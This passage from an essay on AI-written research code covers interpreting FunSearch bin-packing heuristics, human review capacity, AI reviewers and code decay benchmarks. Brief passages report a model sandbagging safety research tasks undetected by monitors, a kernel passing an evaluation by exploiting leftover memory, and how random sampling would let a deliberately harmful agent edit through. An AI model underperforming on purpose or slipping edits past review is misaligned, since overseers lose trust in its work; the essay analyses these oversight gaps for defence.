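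Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) that FunSearch's heuristics beat the standard ones and that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez tried to interpret them in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025).

They began with a heuristic called c12. The search had developed it for bins of size 150 and items whose sizes are equally likely to be any whole number from 20 to 100. The program is a list of thresholds for the space that would be left in a bin:

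| Space left | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 | 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and leaves at least 50, so there is always a bin that scores 0.99. The heuristic therefore never chooses a bin that scores between 0.9 and 0.98, and the differences among those scores have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez found that ten lines of the program can go. The rest amounts to two rules:

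- If the item would leave no more than about 7 in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
- Otherwise, use the first bin in which it would leave more than 21.

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives, and the bins in use have 75 and 100 units free. BestFit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15 that can never be filled because no item is smaller than 20. The two rules put it in the second bin, leaving a gap of 40 that a later item may fill.

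If this explanation is right, c12 should do badly on short sequences, because keeping useful gaps open only helps if enough items arrive to fill them. Herrmann and Pallez confirmed this. With 500 items, c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit, but with fewer than 90 it did worse on average. Their two-rule version used exactly as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of 1,000 tests and differed by one bin in the rest.

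Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed part of this, namely that several of their heuristics use nearly full bins only when the fit is very tight. Their claim of interpretability therefore largely holds for c12.

### A score that depends on the neighboring bin

A second heuristic, c14, is shorter and much harder to understand. FunSearch developed it for bins of size 100 and for item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, in which most items are of medium size and only about 8% are smaller than 20. For an item of size s and a bin with free space b, it calculates

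f = (b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³,

where c is the largest free space in any bin, normally 100. Then it reverses the sign of f for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list.

A competent programmer can describe each of these steps. The last one is the strange part, because a bin's position in the list has nothing to do with how well an item fits. Take an item of size 50 and three bins, the last of them empty:

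| Free space, in list order | Scores before the last step | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 100 | −33.5, −5.3, −4.1 | −33.5, 28.2, 1.2 |
| 90, 60, 100 | −5.3, −33.5, −4.1 | −5.3, −28.2, 29.4 |

In the first row, the item goes into the bin with 90 free. The second row has the same bins in a different order, and the item goes into the empty bin. The heuristic's success depends on its last step, even though that step makes the least sense. Without it, the heuristic would choose the empty bin in both rows, and it would open a new bin for almost every item that doesn't fit some bin exactly, which is about the worst possible strategy.

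Herrmann and Pallez plotted f and saw that a bin's final score is high if the bin is nearly empty or the bin before it is nearly full. The preference for nearly empty bins resembles WorstFit, so they gave 50,000 items to c14 and recorded what WorstFit would have done at each decision. When both used a partly filled bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used a partly filled one.

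They then measured how much space WorstFit would have left in those cases, and it was mostly less than about 20. In practice, c14 fills a bin exactly if it can. If it can't, it uses the emptiest old bin that would keep more than about 20 free, and if there is no such bin, it opens a new one. This is c12's strategy with different details, and it works for the same reason, since few items are small enough to fill a gap of less than about 20.

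The threshold of roughly 21 appears nowhere in the code. c14 has no fitted constants, only squares and cubes, so it would easily pass the draft rule's limit of thirty fitted values. Its description is also only approximate, because c14's choices differ noticeably from it.

### What algebra can recover

Herrmann and Pallez also examined a heuristic from EoH, a later system whose language model writes a plain-English idea along with each program. They found its formula hard to explain too. A little algebra gets further with this one than with c14, because each bin's score depends only on that bin and the item. If g is the gap that the item would leave, the main part of the score simplifies to

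s √g / (s + g).

Another term matters only for gaps of 0 or 1, whose scores it raises far above the rest. For an item of size 40, a gap of 1 scores 5.4, a gap of 10 scores 2.5, a gap of 20 scores 3.0 and a gap of 30 scores 3.13. A new bin scores 3.10. The heuristic therefore accepts a gap of 1 or 30 but opens a new bin rather than leaving a gap of 10 or 20. Setting the scores of an old and a new bin equal shows that, for an item of size s up to half the bin's size, the smallest acceptable large gap is s² / (100 − s). This is about 27 for an item of size 40 and about 20 for one of size 36.

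The code has one more term, which adds 0.8 to the score if the gap is more than three times the item's size and 0.3 otherwise. According to the comment beside it, this term penalizes large bins. But the highest score wins, so the term favors large bins, and a reviewer who trusted the comment would have thought it did the opposite.

### The simpler program

Herrmann and Pallez turned their explanation into a heuristic with two parameters, a and b (here b is a threshold, not the free space in a bin):

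1. If the item would leave at most a in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin in which it would leave at least b, chosen by a standard method such as FirstFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.

With a = 5, b = 24 and FirstFit, this program used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on c12's own kind of data. With a = 1, b = 21 and WorstFit, it used 0.12% fewer than c14. The second difference is only about one bin in 830 and is best treated as a tie, but a tie is still a reason to prefer the program that people can explain.

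Herrmann and Pallez also tried other distributions of item sizes. The new heuristic beat both the standard methods and the machine-written ones, and c14 did so badly on one distribution that its results didn't fit on the graph. The comparison somewhat favored the new heuristic, because they chose new values of a and b for each distribution but left c12 and c14 unchanged. They acknowledge that their heuristic with fixed values is specialized too. But people could adjust it because they knew what a and b meant, and finding good values took minutes on a laptop. Nobody would know which part of c14 to adjust for larger items.

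The explanation also shows the new heuristic's main weakness. On a short sequence of small items, it may leave a gap of up to b in every bin, so it can use up to c / (c − b) times as many bins as necessary. With c = 100 and b = 21, that is up to 27% more.

### Whether the code helped

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that c14 is not interpretable. They use a definition from earlier research, which requires that a user can correctly and efficiently predict a method's results. This is close to what "explained" means here. They needed expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments to analyze c14, and they say a complete black box would have required the same analysis.

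That last claim is slightly overstated. They learned from the code that c14 prefers an exact fit, and the plot of its formula led them to compare it with WorstFit. With a neural network that behaved the same way, they would have had to guess both. Still, the code was only a starting point, and they found the threshold through experiments.

Other readers got less from the code. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the heuristics themselves. Researchers who wanted a better heuristic ran another search with a language model.

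But FunSearch deserves some credit for the simpler heuristic. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing a better method than BestFit existed may have helped them find theirs. They also note that Romera-Paredes and colleagues intended researchers to examine a machine's proposals and develop them further. To learn how much the code contributed, someone could give c14 to one group of specialists and tell another only that BestFit can be beaten by 3%. If both groups found the two-parameter rule equally often, the code would have been useful as proof that an improvement was possible, and a neural network would have been just as useful.

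### A procedure for explaining found code

The same steps can be used on an optimizer or a learning rule:

1. *Delete what has no effect.* Remove one line or term at a time and run the program again. Reading alone is unreliable here, since STOKE's useless-looking copy was essential and the one in the human sorting routine was not.
2. *Plot the function* over the inputs that occur in practice. The formula in c14 changes direction for nearly empty bins, but with typical item sizes this hardly matters.
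3. *Compare its decisions with a known algorithm's.* Both must face the same situation each time, because one different choice changes everything that follows. Then look for what the cases of disagreement have in common.
4. *State a hypothesis* that predicts something nobody has measured yet, such as c12's poor results on short sequences.
5. *Write a simpler program from the hypothesis*, without copying anything from the original that the hypothesis doesn't explain.
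6. *Test it on new data*, including conditions in which the advantage should disappear.

If the simpler program does as well as the original, the laboratory should use it instead. If it does worse, the difference shows how much the explanation leaves out. Lion and VAD-CFR were simplified using parts of this procedure, by deleting statements or mechanisms and testing what remained.

RS-MR, the unexplained optimizer from OPTScientist, would be a good one to try to explain. Muon is the obvious algorithm to compare it with. A researcher could save the weights and gradients at many points in a training run, compute both optimizers' updates at each point, and find out when RS-MR's gates close. If they close mainly on noisy gradients, for instance, a simpler optimizer could measure the noise directly, and the advantage over Muon should shrink with larger batches.

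The first three steps are easy to automate. In *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), van Stein, Kononova and Bäck propose making explanation a regular part of automated algorithm design. A language model would propose algorithms, and a benchmarking system would test many variants to estimate how much each component and setting contributes. Other software would describe the structure of the test problems and group similar ones. Researchers could then derive rules about which components suit which problems and use these rules in the next search. For bin packing, it would be useful to describe each problem by its number of items and the share of very small ones.

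The proposal would make explanations easier to find, but measuring how much each part of the code contributes doesn't explain why it contributes. For c14, the measurement would show that subtracting the neighbor's score is essential. Someone would still have to discover that this subtraction produces a threshold, and that the threshold works because few items can fill a small gap.

### What an explanation costs

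Computing is a small part of the work for bin packing, where a test takes seconds, but a larger part for training code. Testing a 25-line function by deleting each line in turn, with three of autoresearch's five-minute runs per deletion, takes a little over six hours on one graphics processor.

Expert time is scarcer. The paper on c14 presents only the successful experiments, so the work took longer than a reader might guess. If such an analysis took two specialists a week, a search producing one comparable component every working day would require ten specialists, all of whom knew the field well enough to recognize a disguised version of WorstFit. A laboratory could do this only for its most important components, as with the tests of reviewers' understanding.

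Language models could reduce the work of explaining such code by proposing hypotheses and writing the simpler programs. Their explanations would need the same tests as explanations written by people. According to the comment in EoH's code, large bins get a penalty, but scoring two bins would have been enough to refute this.

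## Reviewing code in the volume that machines produce

Explaining a single component can take specialists a week, so a laboratory will do it for only a few. Someone still has to read the rest of the code to check it for faults. There is a limit to how fast people can read code, and researchers measured it long before machines wrote much code.

### How fast people can read code

At Cisco, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes the 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer faults per line in changes longer than 200 lines, and the article recommends at most 400 lines in one review. The limit on speed is 400 to 500 lines an hour, though people sometimes quote the size limit as a speed. According to a passage from the study quoted on mikeconley.ca,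 reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer faults than average in 87% of cases.

The company that sells the review tool wrote the study. The study counted only the faults reviewers found, so a well-written large change would look the same as a badly reviewed one.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and accounted for the developers' ability. Code reviews found more than half of the defects when developers reviewed 200 lines an hour or less. But these developers were reviewing their own programs. Oertel and colleagues' participants missed many more faults in code they had never seen, so half is probably optimistic for a person reviewing an agent's code.

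Careful review therefore runs at about 200 lines an hour, and 400 is close to the fastest speed at which it still works.

### Ten times as much code

The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a financial services company that began using Cursor, an AI coding tool. Its output rose from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000. Reading the old output took between 62.5 and 125 hours a month. The new output takes

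250,000 / 400 = 625 hours

250,000 / 200 = 1,250 hours.

People lose concentration after 60 to 90 minutes of review. If each reviewer manages two hours a day on 20 days a month, the company needs 16 to 32 reviewers, where two to four used to be enough.

It also had a backlog of a million unreviewed lines. If its reviewers had kept reading 25,000 lines a month, the backlog would have grown by 225,000 lines a month and reached a million after about four and a half months. These figures are second-hand, from Joni Klippert, the chief executive of a security company that was working with the firm and sells help with such problems.

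People can review 250,000 lines a month if there are enough of them. Cisco's 50 developers reviewed 320,000 lines a month, which at 400 lines an hour would take each of them 16 hours. But companies adopt agents partly to employ fewer engineers. In a memo quoted in the same report, Meta's chief technology officer writes that tens of people can now do projects that once needed hundreds. If five people had to review Cisco's 320,000 lines, each would spend 160 hours a month on it, which is all the working hours of a full-time job.

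### What developers do about it

Many developers read code less carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per Anthropic engineer tripled in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that many of its customers' code changes "get skims rather than deep reads". Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering leaders began to worry about this in January 2026, when new models began to write more and better code. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, developers with AI tools release more software but work longer hours and fix more problems after release.

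A few companies still have people review all their code. The Star reports that Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the startup Elvex, requires this because otherwise something will break and nobody will know why. Steve Ruiz, who founded the whiteboard company Tldraw, stopped accepting code from outside contributors when the company received a large number of changes, apparently from bots.

One team at OpenAI replaced human code review with automated checks. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes how agents spent five months writing every line of a product that has daily users inside the company. A commentary with a similar title, *Harness Engineering*, puts the code at more than a million lines, which would take one person 2,500 to 5,000 hours to read. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) reports that the team conducts no human code reviews and that its output rose from 3.5 proposed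 changes per engineer per week to 70 as the models improved.

That product is ordinary software, but an anecdote about OpenAI suggests that laboratories are not always stricter with the code that trains their models. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand*, quotes Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who looked through an AI-written kernel with OpenAI engineers. By Nanos's account, the engineers knew the hardware and the concepts well but had no idea what the code did line by line. Nanos was not alarmed, since the AI had tested the kernel and it was correct and fast. The kernel was source code, so it would probably satisfy a code-only rule, even though the engineers responsible for it could not read it.

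### How often the changes are good enough

Skipping review is risky because many AI-written changes that pass a project's tests still have problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects, who decide what goes into those projects, judged 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written each one. Even after METR allowed for inconsistent judgments, the maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the projects' tests. Some had poor style, and others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

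METR measured the maintainers' inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. One person's approval or refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so current agents should do better.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a harder benchmark around the same question, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed criteria for every task and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. Tests check what the code does, scripts check its formatting and scope, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.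 A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Each score is a lower limit on the share of changes that passed every blocker, not a merge rate. Because no change can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have passed. If those changes met 80% of the criteria on average, the pass rate was 0.455 / 0.8, or about 57%.

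On hard tasks, maintainers would probably merge half or somewhat more of the best models' changes. They should merge routine edits, like a new batch size, more often. Still, a laboratory that merged everything its agents proposed would accept many changes that an experienced maintainer would send back.

### Smaller changes and a single file

The Cisco data suggest that an hour of review is more productive when changes are smaller, but splitting changes doesn't reduce the number of lines to review. At 200 lines per review, 250,000 lines a month require 1,250 reviews. Splitting can also hide a fault that spans two pieces. Suppose one change adds an option to skip a data check but leaves the option off. If another change turns it on three weeks later, the second reviewer sees only one changed word and could miss that the check is now skipped.

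A single editable file reduces the reading, because nobody has to follow each edit. After a night of autoresearch, a reviewer can compare train.py with the last version that a person approved. Reading all 630 lines takes between an hour and a half and just over three hours, however many edits produced them. The 23,000 edits that a thousand agents might leave every morning would take no longer to review if they all ended up in one file of this length. The laboratory has to cap the length, though, since a file that grows with every round soon takes days to read. The single-file limit also rules out improvements that would need changes elsewhere.

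Programs can enforce limits on the size and scope of a change before a person reviews it. FrontierCode's scope checks test which files a change touches, how many lines it adds, and whether it stays within a given function. A lab could use the same checks to send oversized edits back to the agent.

It could also limit submissions to what its reviewers can read. Ten reviewers working 40 hours a month each can read 80,000 to 160,000 lines a month. Within that limit, a sensible agent would submit the changes with the largest gain per line and drop the rest. This might sacrifice little improvement, because in sessions like Karpathy's a few edits bring most of it. The loss would matter more in a race against a competitor that merges everything.

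### Reading a sample

Reading a random tenth of the changes takes a tenth of the time. If a reviewer finds half of the faults in the code that he or she reads, the chance of catching any particular fault is

0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

A random 5% sample has a 1 − 0.95^k chance of catching at least one of k similar faults, which is 64% for 20 faults and 92% for 50. Sampling is therefore good for detecting whether an agent repeats a mistake, such as leaving out error checks. It gives little protection against a single harmful edit, and an agent that deliberately inserted one would have a 95% chance of success.

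Reading the most sensitive code in full is a better use of the same hours. In training code, that would include anything that affects the evaluation, loads files or selects data. If this is 5% of the financial company's monthly output, reviewers would need 31 to 63 hours to read it, half the time they needed to review all the company's code before it had agents. According to The Star, Cursor is building a tool to help engineers find the changes that most need checking.

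The weak point is sorting the changes that people need to read from those they can skip. A program that sorts by file name will miss a harmless-looking utility function that the evaluation happens to call. If a language model does the sorting, people will never see the changes it wrongly labels safe. To find out how often such errors happen, the laboratory has to check a random sample of the changes labeled safe. It has to draw the sample after the agents have submitted their work, so that they can't predict which changes people will read.

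### AI reviewers

Anthropic responded to its own code review bottleneck with a reviewer made of several AI agents, which it runs on nearly every change. The share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The tool cannot approve changes, so a person still makes that decision.

According to Anthropic's figures, published by InfoQ (2026), the AI reviewer reported problems in 31% of changes under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines, with averages of 0.5 and 7.5 problems per change. These averages imply more than 10 reported problems per thousand lines in the small changes, but fewer than 7.5 in the large ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, but the AI reviewer may also miss more problems in them, as people do. If it does, small changes are useful even when no person reads them.

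Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the tool rarely raises false alarms, but it isn't evidence about the faults the tool misses, which matter more to a laboratory that wants its people to read less code. AI reviewers can find things that people have missed. While auditing the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a security vulnerability in code that was already part of an open-source project.

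How much an AI reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the person. Suppose the AI finds 80% of faults and the person 50%. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

If an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults and a person misses all of the same ones, adding the person doesn't catch any more. The same problem can arise when one model reviews code that another wrote, and particularly when a model reviews its own code. An agent that misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the result. A laboratory can measure how much the reviewers' misses overlap by planting faults in a few changes every month and recording who finds which. It should use different models to write and review code if that lowers the overlap.

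People may also read less carefully once an AI reviewer has reported no problems. Their 50% catch rate would then fall, and the AI and human together may do hardly better than the AI alone.

### Summaries written by the agent

An agent can write a summary of its change in seconds, and a reviewer can read it in a minute. The Cisco study offers some evidence of how such notes affect review. In about 15% of the reviews, the developer had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found almost no faults in these changes. Reviewers might have checked only that the code matched the notes, or developers might have noticed their own mistakes while explaining the code. The study's examination of 300 of these reviews favored the second explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

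The result may not carry over to agents. A developer has to go through the code again to write an explanation, but a language model can produce a fluent one without checking the code. For example, the comment in EoH's bin-packing heuristic described a bonus as a penalty. Reviewers could read the code before the summary and treat any mismatch as a fault. This protects them from a misleading summary but takes longer than reading the code alone.

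It would help more if agents wrote code that needed no summary, but training a model to write readable code is much harder than training it to pass tests. Tests can score an attempt in a few seconds, while a person needs 15 to 30 minutes to review 100 lines. A million such reviews would take 250,000 to 500,000 hours. Developers can have a language model judge readability instead, as Cognition does in FrontierCode, but models' ratings of code agree poorly with people's. The agent would then learn to write code that the model rates highly, which people may not find readable. Without a reward for readability, training favors whatever passes the tests and produces clear code only incidentally, if at all.

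### Tests and proofs instead of reading

Some engineers want to stop reading code. In *Complexity and Creativity in Software Engineering*, Mortimer (2026) argues that AI has made all code write-only, and that teams should replace line-by-line review with detailed tests. People would specify what the program must do, and machines would write and check it.

This works well where an exact specification exists, as it did for the multiplication routine that STOKE's prover checked. Proof checkers such as Lean extend this to longer arguments. A person reads only the statement that the program must satisfy, and the computer checks the proof, which can run to thousands of lines. In training code, a laboratory could ask for a proof that an optimizer opens no files, or that it doesn't change a weight whose gradient has always been zero. It could also ask for a proof that the penalty is never negative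 in DPO, the learning rule that Lu and colleagues wrote down after studying a network.

The laboratory needs experiments to find out whether an optimizer will train next year's models well. Nobody can prove this in advance, because it depends on data and models that no specification describes.

Even where a specification seems possible, checking code against it takes judgment. A fast kernel adds numbers in a different order from the plain version and therefore rounds them differently, so the two outputs rarely match exactly. Someone has to decide how much difference the specification should allow, and the right amount depends on what the kernel is for. If the limit is too tight, good kernels fail, and if it is too loose, a kernel that skips small terms to save time passes.

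Instructions for experiment code leave more decisions to the agent. Suppose an agent is told to compare two optimizers fairly and report the average loss. It has to decide how many learning rates to try for each, which random seeds to use, and what to do with runs that crash. If it leaves crashed runs out of the average, an unstable optimizer looks better than it is, even though the program follows the instruction and passes all its tests. The researcher could have specified how to handle crashes, but only after thinking of them, and people often think of such details when they read the code that handles them.

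FrontierCode contains an example of a requirement that tests miss. One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output on the screen is the same, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will reach it. The maintainer had foreseen this problem and made it a blocker.

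This kind of foresight takes time. A maintainer spent 40 hours on one FrontierCode task, long enough to read 8,000 to 16,000 lines of code. Reading is therefore a much faster way to check a single change. A specification is worth writing when it can be used to test thousands of attempts, as the evaluation in autoresearch is, or when a mistake would be so serious that the laboratory wants both a specification and a human reading.

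### Faults that reading misses

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released an agent that writes kernels and reported that many of them ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Users soon reran one with a claimed speedup of 150 times and found it about three times slower than the standard version. The evaluation ran a reference program first, which left the correct answer in the processor's memory. The kernel then received the same block of memory for its output, so it appeared to have produced the whole answer although it did only part of the calculation. When users ran the kernel before the reference program, it failed. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its results.

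The kernel was ordinary source code. A reviewer might have noticed that it left part of its output unwritten, but this looks like a simple bug that any test would catch. To see why the test didn't catch it, the reviewer would also have had to read the evaluation and know how the software reuses memory. A ban on editing the evaluation, like the one in autoresearch, would not have helped, because the kernel didn't change the evaluation. Simple precautions, such as filling the memory with random numbers before each test, would have worked better. A laboratory should also treat a very large gain as a probable error until someone has explained it.

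Agents can also deliver correct code that is worse than they could have written. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done this on some safety research tasks without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed it. Reviewers would also struggle to catch this, because they look for faults in the code they receive, and a mediocre optimizer may have none. The laboratory would have to give the same task to another model or a person and compare the results.

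## Keeping code readable over many rounds of changes

Reviewers judge one change at a time, so they can approve every change and still end up with a program that nobody can follow. Suppose an agent adds five lines that treat the first hundred training steps differently. The lines are clear and the score improves slightly, so a reviewer accepts them. After fifty such edits, a reader has to work out which of the fifty special cases apply at step 80, and in what order.

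### Why clutter builds up

Automated research keeps an edit if the score improves. Removing a line that does nothing doesn't improve the score, so such lines tend to stay. Each round also starts from the previous round's code. An agent that has to change a 300-line function will usually add to it, because splitting it up first is extra work that doesn't raise the score.

Random variation between training runs adds more clutter, since a useless edit can set a new record by luck. Suppose that none of n edits has any effect. The first beats the original score with probability 1/2, the second beats both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on. On average the search therefore keeps

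1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

useless edits. For the 126 experiments in nasuy's autoresearch session, this comes to about 4.4. The number may be higher in practice, because after each real improvement the next useless edit has only one new score to beat. The random seed of 137 was probably an edit of this kind.

Long before language models could write code, researchers met this problem in genetic programming, the evolutionary search that *CodeEvolve* (2025) names as the root of automated program optimization. In the 1990s they noticed that programs kept growing after their scores had stopped improving, and called this bloat. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food, with and without selection by score, and concluded in 1997 that selection caused the growth. They reasoned that once a search has a good program, most of the new programs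 that survive have the same score as the old ones, and there are far more long programs with a given behavior than short ones. For example, there are very few ways to write x + 1 with three symbols but a great many with thirty. A search with no preference for short programs therefore drifts toward long ones.

In the search that found Lion, about 70% of the statements in a typical late program had no effect. Language models don't edit at random, so they leave fewer such statements, but the counting argument applies to any search that scores only performance. Training may also make language models wordy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, suggests two causes. Reward models tend to favor long answers, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, is biased toward longer answers, especially when they are wrong. The review found no study that tested how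 either one affects code quality.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. It contains 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives an extended specification and has to build on its own earlier code, without remembering the conversation that produced it. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests.

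In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

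Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in a few large functions. If C(f) is the cyclomatic complexity of function f and L(f) is its number of lines, then

mass(f) = C(f) · √L(f)

erosion = (mass of the functions with C above 10) / (mass of all functions).

For example, a program might have three functions. The first has 100 lines and a complexity of 12, the second has 25 lines and a complexity of 4, and the third has 16 lines and a complexity of 3. Their masses are 120, 20 and 12, so the erosion is 120 / 152, or 0.79.

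Verbosity is the share of lines that are unnecessary:

verbosity = (lines that are duplicates or match a wasteful pattern) / (all lines).

The wasteful patterns come from a list of 137 rules, and a line that is both a duplicate and a match counts once.

Fifteen models took the test, and none solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 highly complex functions and ended with 23.7. Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. The share of duplicated lines nearly doubled, while wasteful patterns remained about as common. In the blog post *agent copy pasta*, Orlanski calls the agents "exceptionally lazy" about extending their programs because they don't restructure the code when they should.

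In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, for example, the main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth. It initially used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but the agent replaced that with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had its own pair of nearly identical branches. The function's mass went from 80 to 1,425, so the rest of the program would have had to grow 18-fold to keep erosion constant. Each branch is easy to read, and a reviewer who saw only the last change might have found nothing wrong with it.

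For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to 473 open-source Python repositories written mainly by people.

| Code | Average erosion | Average verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents' programs | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Erosion was about the same in hobby projects (0.33) as in major ones (0.37), so the gap probably isn't due to choosing unusually polished projects. Human code decays too, though more slowly. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories over their histories, and the typical increase was 0.005 from one sampled version to the next, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint for agents. These rates are harder to compare than the averages because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while two sampled versions may be months apart or differ by a few small fixes.

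The agents also had little reason to write tidy code. The standard prompt included an instruction to implement a program that solves the specification completely, followed by "That is all you need to do."

### What instructions achieve

Orlanski and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts on three GPT models. One prompt listed faults to avoid, including heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and giant functions. The other told the agent to plan before writing code. These prompts lowered initial erosion by up to 62.3% and initial verbosity by up to 34.8%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as "up to a third", which matches only the verbosity figure. Quality still fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4, with the list of faults, ended with better code than it started with.

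If instructions lower the starting score by d points and the score then rises by r points per round, the program is back at the level where it would have started without them after d / r rounds. For a gain of ten points, this is

10 / 1.3 = 7.7,

or about eight rounds. The program is still ten points better than one written without instructions, since that one has also been decaying. The instructions therefore delay the decay by eight rounds but don't stop it. A laboratory that plans to run thousands of rounds gains very little from this, although a round in SlopCodeBench is a much larger change than a new batch size. Nobody has tested the calculation beyond eight checkpoints, and the rise must slow down eventually because neither score can exceed 100%.

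Both prompts improved the code but raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%, and the list of faults reduced the share of fully solved checkpoints by 2.4 points. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two software architectures under four sets of instructions and finds that the size of the instructions' effect depends on which architecture the agent is changing. A laboratory should therefore test its instructions on its own code.

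### Newer models

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes models released after the paper. The table shows average scores under different reasoning-effort settings.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 |
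| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Verbosity has improved. GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting is below the human average of 0.19, although the site lists more rules for wasteful code than the paper does, so the comparison is rough. Erosion has hardly changed since GPT-5.5 and is still well above the human figure of 0.34. More reasoning reduces both, but it raised the cost of Opus 5.5 from $0.99 to $4.17 per checkpoint. The leaderboard doesn't give rates of decay, so these models might start with cleaner code and lose quality just as fast.

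### Whether research code decays in the same way

Each round of SlopCodeBench adds a feature, so the programs have to grow. An agent improving an optimizer, by contrast, can replace one formula with another of the same length. Records of program searches are therefore better evidence about research code than SlopCodeBench.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, followed several searches in which older language models, such as GPT-4o, repeatedly rewrote optimization algorithms. The programs generally became longer and more complex. In two of the three kinds of task, the more complex programs tended to score better. For the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the simpler ones did. Growth is therefore sometimes useful, and a laboratory that forbade it would lose some improvements.

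*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four program-search systems similar to AlphaEvolve. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.7 times as many numbers. On programming contest tasks, where the starting programs were already long, neither the length nor the count of numbers changed much.

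This growth looks much milder than in SlopCodeBench, but few of the 100 rounds affected the final program. The typical winner on the mathematical tasks was only six generations away from the starting program, and the other rounds led to dead ends. Growth of 33% over six generations is about 5% per generation. At that rate, a search that built on its own results for hundreds of generations could produce a very long program. The count of numbers in the program deserves more attention than the program's length, because it grew faster and the draft rule allows only thirty fitted values per component.

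Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines the models added in these searches were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. Cleaning up a program may therefore not last, since the next agent doesn't know why a line is missing.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

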